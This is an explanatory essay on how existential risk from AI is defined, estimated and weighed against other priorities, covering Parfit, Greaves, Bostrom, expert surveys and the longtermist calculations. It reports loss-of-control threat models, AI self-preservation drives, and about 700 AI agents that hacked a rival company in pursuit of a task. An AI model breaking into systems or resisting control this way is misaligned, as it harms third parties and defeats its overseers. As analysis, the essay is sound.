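# How the risk of AI catastrophe is weighed against other priorities, and what follows if it is avoided

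## What an existential catastrophe is, and how priorities are compared

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The worry predates advanced AI. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the prospect of machines escaping human control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Leading AI companies now aim to build systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many people in the field expect AI to go well beyond that, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain.

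The same systems might also cure diseases and make the world much richer, which makes the risk hard to weigh. Money and effort spent on avoiding the catastrophe could have gone to treating malaria, and a year's delay in building the technology means a year without its potential benefits. People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about how much is worth giving up to avoid it, and about how good the world would be if humanity succeeded.

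### Extinction, and losses as bad as extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, a definition that Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that severely harms the whole world but from which recovery is possible. The difference is whether the damage is permanent, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to that.

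In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why an existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only an early extinction can be the catastrophe. And if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species and flourished, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be a disaster. She therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but points out that even this leaves out catastrophes that people survive.

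*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes one such case. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but it conserves a population of humans, much as we conserve giant pandas. This is an existential catastrophe because humanity survives but loses nearly everything it might have done. Greaves describes the reverse case, in which an AI that feels nothing replaces humanity but goes on to create vast numbers of other beings with excellent lives. From an impartial point of view that need not be an existential catastrophe, though people who care about humans in particular would still see it as a great loss.

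A permanent world dictatorship is harder to classify, because nobody can be certain that a regime is permanent. Greaves imagines one that will almost surely last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. She measures the loss of potential in expected value. Defining "potential" as the value of the best future still possible would wrongly imply that this takeover destroys none, since the best future could still happen.

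Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a very good future is worth 100, and that before the takeover humanity had an 80% chance of the very good future and a 20% chance of extinction. The expected value was then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Suppose also that a future under the dictators is so grim that it is worth only 5. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The takeover has lowered the expected value by about 74 points.

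Greaves's test, slightly simplified, is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X)).

EV is the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. α is a large fraction, which she suggests setting at 90%, though she allows that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover meets the definition at either value, since 74 is more than 90% of 80.

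If the dictator were instead fairly benign and the resulting future worth 60, the expected value after the takeover would be 60.4. Humanity would have lost about a quarter of the value it could expect, probably for good, but on this test it would not have suffered an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a society under a perfectly secure dictator could turn out anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

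Suppose that AI makes the dictators' rule unbreakable, that only their inner circle knows this, and that the secret later leaks. Everyone's estimate of the future would then collapse, so someone applying the formula carelessly would date the catastrophe to the leak. Greaves prefers to consider only what an event would cause, not what it is evidence for. This dates the catastrophe to the takeover, which caused the loss that the leak revealed.

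A war that killed 99% of people today would leave roughly 80 million survivors, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what they managed to do. If they rebuild, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If they live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, Greaves counts the war as existential even though the species survives. Nobody would know at the time which it was. With a 90% chance of recovery, the war would destroy about a tenth of humanity's expected future, and with a 5% chance, nearly all of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for disasters involving AI, and adds that people could permanently lose their say over the future without any acute disaster.

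### The routes from advanced AI to catastrophe

Some routes begin with people misusing AI. It could help a small group design a new bioweapon or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and a system good only at biology might be enough for the bioweapon, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* points out. Another route is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is more likely if the systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of their developers, their users or society. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Some find extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. A few people could also use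 AI to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes how those in command of a very capable AI could take over covertly, or manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. Better alignment does not protect against this last route and may even open it, because such a group would need an AI that reliably does what its owners want.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

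A simple count of the dead supports most people's view. With about 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone adds another 80 million. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* therefore observes that, for someone who looks only at the present, the second war is only about 1% worse. Parfit was considering how much history may lie ahead. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. The rest could still happen if people recovered from a war, but not if the war killed everyone.

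One need not be a utilitarian to agree with Parfit. He expected classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, to agree because a vast amount of happiness would never come about. He also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie ahead. *High risk, low reward* gives further reasons, including that every nation, culture and family would end and that humanity's projects would never be finished.

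We have to assume that the survivors of the 99% war would recover, and that their descendants would last a long time and live well rather than perish in the next war. If the survivors never recovered, the two wars would be much closer in how bad they are, for the reason already given.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people on 2,507 participants drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. The participants thought humanity needs to prevent extinction but, as Parfit had guessed, did not find it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. They did find it uniquely bad when it meant forgoing a utopian future. The results can't establish which gap is greater, but they suggest that the disagreement is partly about how good the future would be and only partly about ethics.

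### Whose interests count

The ethical part of the disagreement is mostly about people who do not exist yet. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives whose existence depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, a total war that kills all 8 billion people alive is terrible because of the harm to them. The generations who would have followed are not victims, because they never exist to lose anything. On many impersonal views, their absence is by far the larger part of the loss.

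The person-affecting view draws on the appealing idea that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Parfit objected with what he called the non-identity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it has changed who exists. Suppose a country adopts a risky nuclear energy policy that centuries later leads to a disaster that kills thousands. Under a safer policy, those people would never have been born. If their lives were worth living up to the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for them, or for anyone else. Yet there was surely something wrong with choosing it.

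The problem also applies to the dictatorship. Most people born several generations into it would not have existed without it, so on a strict person-affecting view their misery is no reason to have prevented the takeover. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be so very bad will want to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe, but it is not obvious that those who hold the strict person-affecting view can do so.

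Impersonal views also have a problem. The simplest one adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, which implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Parfit rejected this conclusion and looked for a theory that would avoid both problems, but admitted that he had not found one. There are also positions besides these two views. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* records the objection that we have a special responsibility to people now alive, even if future lives have value. Some people give so much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness that they are unsure whether extinction would be bad at all.

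### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Expected value can compare projects as well as futures. A project certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, while one with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 has an expected value of 200. Someone who maximises expected value chooses the second, even though it will very probably save nobody. Many people are reluctant to choose this way, and they become more reluctant as the probability shrinks.

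Nobody can do this calculation for every project in the world, so 80,000 Hours starts with whole problems and looks for those that are large, solvable and neglected. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little money or work the problem already gets, which matters because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger percentage. Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more dollar.

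A larger problem can be a worse place to spend the next $1 million than a smaller one if it already receives much more money. In an invented example, solving one problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Solving a second would be worth 10,000 units, and the world spends $10 billion a year on it. For both, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first problem by 1% and does 1 unit of good. The same amount increases spending on the second by 0.01% and does 0.1 units of good.

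80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to poverty. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and governments worldwide spend under $200 billion a year on development aid. The United States, where about 40 million people live in relative poverty, spends $1.7 trillion on domestic welfare. Government agencies in rich countries will pay more than $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. There is reason for some caution about these figures, because the comparison of health treatments that led to the founding of 80,000 Hours contained mistakes that exaggerated the top result. The best treatments were still much better than average once the mistakes were corrected.

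Judging the scale of a problem is partly a moral question, so better data would not settle every ranking. Around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, and philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending the practice. How that compares with child mortality depends on how much the suffering of a chicken or a fish matters. The moral judgement matters even more for existential risk, where the scale is either the 8 billion people now alive or those people and everyone who might come after them. Strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today, depends on giving the far future something like full moral weight.

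The test is also better suited to deciding where the next dollar or the next year of someone's career would do the most good than to deciding whether to delay advanced AI by a year. A delay doesn't allocate anyone's budget, and its main drawback is that everyone goes without the benefits of AI in the meantime. To judge a delay, one has to return to expected value and estimate the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely.

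## How likely the catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can work out its probability from past cases. The available figures are judgements, mostly from AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two).

### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the newest large forecast, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters from 19 May to 10 June 2026. They estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks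 by 2030, the estimate was 10%, out of 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

These probabilities are for an event that would kill at least 830 million of the 8.3 billion people alive, which is not the same as an existential catastrophe. Such an event might leave more than seven billion people to rebuild. An AI that took permanent control while killing few people would be an existential catastrophe, but these probabilities wouldn't cover it.

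In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI that can improve itself. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and about 8% found it not at all plausible. These answers are hard to convert into a probability of any specific outcome.

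In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of the 2,778 who replied, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reproduces a December 2024 survey with a median of 10%, in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

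Older estimates come from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from a range of threats and argued with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and the specialists put it roughly ten times higher. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120, compared with 0.1% for nuclear war.

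Some individuals give more extreme estimates, both high and low. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.9%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), while the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he added that the risk from present models is low.

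AI systems also tend to answer 10%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them Grace's question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have published, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 more independent estimates.

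### Why the answers differ

Some of the variation comes from wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome overall. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years and gave a median of 5%, the same as the first group, which had no time limit.

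The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect among college graduates. Showing people the odds of some rare events beforehand lowered estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training might protect them from such effects, but they did not test this.

People also lose track of the time horizon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low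 well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So most of the risk the sceptics saw was of harm that would come later or fall short of an existential catastrophe.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but it counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic. Hubinger meant everyone dying, whereas Grace and colleagues also counted permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects that an AI takeover would leave people alive could consistently answer 30% to Grace's question and almost zero to Hubinger's.

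The estimates may also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard. Before it began, they answered nearly the same question as Grace's researchers, and their median fell in the 40–60% band. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI risk as a leading concern. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues reached took part in their survey. Grace's team had kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, and found no sign that non-response had greatly changed the results.

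Asking people for the probability of extinction can also prompt a concern they may not raise themselves. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that the worries researchers described in their own words were mostly more immediate and social. This is compatible with Grace's results, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else.

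Part of the disagreement is about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that we can turn off if it misbehaves, while the other expects sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, including staying switched on. This is weak evidence that learning about safety makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to study it, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a single fellowship. In the tournament, four months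 of discussion, with money offered for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

### The case for a very low estimate, or none

David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *High risk, low reward*, doesn't think existential risk is very high. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he said he admired effective altruism for demanding good evidence about charities, but that its most speculative claims about the far future have no comparable support. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and will change society over decades because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly.

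Khlaaf is right that nobody will be around to confirm a forecast of extinction, but some of the claims leading up to such a forecast can be checked. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. If the years pass without one, that will count against the people who expected it.

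Forecasts of AI's abilities that can now be checked were mostly too low. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your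 career?* Few people can have expected this fourteen years before the deadline, though the event alone doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong.

Faster progress should raise the estimates of people who think that speed makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose someone accepts the 2026 panel's estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Ignoring the cases in between, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate rises to 6.8%.

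It is too early to conclude that the worried side is right. The tournament's most and least worried forecasters agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run questions, so their dispute about extinction was not mainly about how fast AI would improve. Forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far also did not correlate with their views on long-run risk.

How AI systems behave is more relevant here than how they score on tests. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. This counts against the view that AI is a tool that stays where its owners put it. It also weakens the argument that slow adoption will limit the risk, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers needn't wait for them to adopt it. But the agents were pursuing a task, and the episode is not evidence that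 they wanted power. Killing everyone is also much harder than hacking. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, points out that the steps in making a virus must happen in the right order and conditions, or the process fails. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The events of 2026 make it harder to defend an estimate of practically zero, but they aren't enough to determine whether the right figure is 1% or 20%.

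### Acting on a probability that nobody trusts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He still thought 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and concluded that we should be cautious, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This reasoning is sensible if the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above some threshold, which depends on the precaution's drawbacks and how well it works, so if every credible estimate is above that threshold, we can act without knowing which estimate is right.

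Suppose a project costs $1 billion and removes one-thousandth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. If we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the project's value varies with the estimated risk as follows.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 830,000 | about $1,200 |
| 1% | 83,000 | about $12,000 |
| 0.01% | 830 | about $1.2 million |

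A government that will pay $1 million to save a life should fund the project if the risk is above about 0.012%. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is ten times that. A donor who could instead save a child for about $3,000 through one of GiveWell's charities should fund it only if the risk is above about 4%. Grace's median of 5% is just above that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is well below it. The disagreement between the experts therefore has little effect on the government's decision but could change the donor's.

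A reader commenting on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true for the government in this example, but not for the donor. At 2%, the project costs the donor about $6,000 per life, which is more than the charity costs. At 17%, it costs about $700, which is less.

One could try to get round this by averaging the estimates. Someone who gives equal weight to 10% and 0.01% should act on about 5%. But if they give the high estimate a weight of only one in twenty, the average falls to about 0.5% and the charity is again the better choice. The weights are also guesses, and experts who disagree about the probability will disagree about the weights too.

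The same goes for the assumption that the project removes one-thousandth of the risk, which I trust less than any of the survey medians.

 If the project removed one-hundredth instead, the donor's threshold would fall from about 4% to 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure.

Acting on a false alarm also does harm beyond the money spent. Thorstad argues that lobbying over existential risk provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, which made it harder to deal with fraud and deepfake pornography. A year's delay to advanced AI would cost far more than $1 billion, so the probability needed to justify it would be correspondingly higher.

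All these thresholds count only people now alive. Including possible future generations would lower them enormously, perhaps so far that even 0.01% would be enough for the donor. But letting tiny probabilities of vast benefits decide everything can be criticized as fanaticism.

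## The argument from the size of the future

A donor who counts only people now alive has to know whether the risk of extinction is nearer 1% or 10% before choosing between reducing it and saving children from malaria. Nick Bostrom and several later philosophers argue that this donor has left out almost everyone the catastrophe would affect. Their argument has five premises:

1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
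2. The number of people who could live in the future is vast.
3. An existential catastrophe would prevent most of those lives, or make them far worse, and this would be a loss.
4. We can lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
5. When we use money or effort to help others, we should choose the option with the most expected value.

If all five are true, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe does more good than almost anything else we could do for other people.

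### Bostrom's calculations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. It could then hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second if minds can run on computers.

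Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we can influence lasts for years or decades. If a settled universe would flourish for a billion years, raising the probability of getting there by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

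Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument doesn't need other planets. He assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people. If each lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶.

Suppose we lower existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of one is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

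10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

For the 8.3 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 83 lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value and that these values add up. It also assumes that avoiding this one catastrophe secures all 10¹⁶ lives, which is too optimistic if another catastrophe is likely to follow.

In a second, more extreme example, Bostrom gave a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, and supposed that we lower the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He valued this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs give 0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, which shows how much the size of the future dominates the calculation. From such calculations he derived Maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximise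 the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers then at Oxford, compare spending on the far future with the best ordinary charity. They define the far future as everything more than about 100 years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions we face, such as how to spend money to help others or which career to choose, the best options are those that are best for the far future. They also claim that most of the good these options do comes after the first 100 years.

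Their benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. To show that $100 can do more good elsewhere, they need to estimate how many people will ever live. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ people, if humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital beings spread across the Milky Way.

The largest scenarios contribute most to the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that number. But if someone who expects 10 billion people a century for a million years adds a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years, the expected number becomes about 100 times larger. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Many readers will object that this figure comes from guesses about space travel and conscious computers, so Greaves and MacAskill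 also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest estimate assumes no chance of either technology.

For AI, they assume that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. This lowers the risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Each $100 then lowers it by 10⁻¹², which is worth 100 lives if there are 10¹⁴ people to come. They make similar estimates for finding the remaining large asteroids and for preparing health systems against pandemics. The table gives the expected lives saved, or their equivalent, for each $100.

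| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparation | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI work does more good per dollar than bednets, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. But AI work would still come out ahead if those figures were much lower. If the chance of catastrophe is the AI sceptics' 0.12%, and $1 billion removes only one-thousandth of that risk, each $100 does as much good as saving 12 lives, or 480 times as much as bednets. When only living people counted, the risk had to exceed about 4% for AI work to be the better choice for a donor who could instead save a child for $3,000. With 10¹⁴ future people,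 that threshold falls to about 0.0003%. Worried and sceptical forecasters both put the risk above that, so their dispute no longer affects the choice.

These claims are about the effect of an additional dollar in a world that spends little on the problem. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns only a small set of risks and choices.

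### Discounting the future

Economists often give future benefits less weight because, for example, people may be richer by then and need the money less. Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

If future welfare is discounted at 1% a year, a steady stream of welfare that never ends is worth about 100 years of welfare today, because 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Bostrom's billion people living for a billion years would then count for about a billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10 lives instead of 100 million.

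But few people would accept what the same rate implies over long periods. Compounded over a thousand years, 1% a year would make preventing one death now matter as much as preventing about 21,000 deaths in the year 3026. *Strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that if you leave broken glass where a child will step on it, it makes little difference whether the child is alive today or will be born in a hundred years. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

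Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

Someone can care more about people alive now without discounting future lives by the year. If every future person counts for a thousandth as much as a living one, Bostrom's 100 million lives become 100,000, which is still far more than 83. Giving future people less weight defeats the argument only if the weight keeps shrinking over time or is tiny from the start.

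### Whether it is good to create happy people

Many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. If it is correct, the lives that extinction would prevent are no loss, and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives should be left out of the calculation.

The philosopher John Broome developed a well-known argument against the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an excellent life, and the choice affects nobody else. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the childless one, and therefore as good as each other. But the world where the child has an excellent life is clearly better.

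A defender of neutrality can answer that the childless world is incomparable with the other two, meaning that it is neither better nor worse than they are, nor exactly as good. This removes the contradiction, but it has a strange result. Give the welfare in each world a number:

| World | Couple's welfare | Child's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | no child |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 79 | 90 |

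C is better than B, because the couple lose 1 and the child gains 40. If C were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, which contradicts neutrality. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the couple are slightly worse off and the child exists, so adding the child, which is supposed to be neutral, has cancelled out a harm to the couple.

Someone who accepts this result can keep the intuition, and for them extinction is not a loss on the scale that Bostrom calculated. Greaves and MacAskill offer such a person another argument, which applies to AI but not to asteroids. A superintelligence that took over might fill the galaxy with other minds, whose welfare would also matter. A dictator with such an AI might want billions of followers. The future population would then be enormous whatever we did, but our choices would affect how well it lived. Most views about population,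 including many that are neutral about adding people, imply that it is better for such a population to live well. The strictest person-affecting views do not, for the same reason that they have trouble condemning the dictatorship, and Greaves and MacAskill see this as a reason to reject them.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

The predictable effects of most of our actions seem to fade over time. If this were true of all of them, we could do little for the far future, however many people it contained. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions persist. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly not evolve again, and a superintelligent ruler could copy itself and stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts. An action that makes such an outcome less likely can therefore matter for a very long time.

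We still have to know whether an action makes catastrophe less likely. Even a shopping trip can affect who is born centuries later. Greaves argued in earlier work that such effects needn't trouble us, because we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so they cancel out in expected value. She was more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and can't tell how to weigh those reasons against each other.

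Alignment research is a possible example, since it may prevent a takeover by AI but make a takeover by people easier. Suppose it is reasonable to think that $1 billion of this research lowers existential risk by one in 100,000, and equally reasonable to think that it raises the risk by the same amount. With 10¹⁴ future people, the research either saves a billion lives in expectation or loses a billion. A larger future population doesn't help us decide, because it multiplies the harm as much as the benefit.

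Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to consider safety work as likely to backfire as to succeed. They describe what someone would have to believe for bednets to be a better use of money than safety work on the lowest estimate of the future population. For example, such a person could believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001% and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill find this unreasonable, but they are less confident about people who hold vague ranges of probabilities instead of exact numbers. They add that if we know too little to act, we could fund research or save the money until we know more.

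They are right that ignorance alone is no reason to do nothing. But they also imagine medieval longtermists, who might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and who would also have been acting on their best estimates. Of the projects in the table above, looking for asteroids seems unlikely to do much harm, but on the lowest estimate it does much less good than buying bednets. AI work has by far the largest expected benefit, but it is also where a well-meant project could most easily make things worse.

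The donor can't avoid this problem by buying bednets, because saving lives has distant effects too. Bostrom thinks that if we saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves, and that this effect could be good or bad.

### Fanaticism

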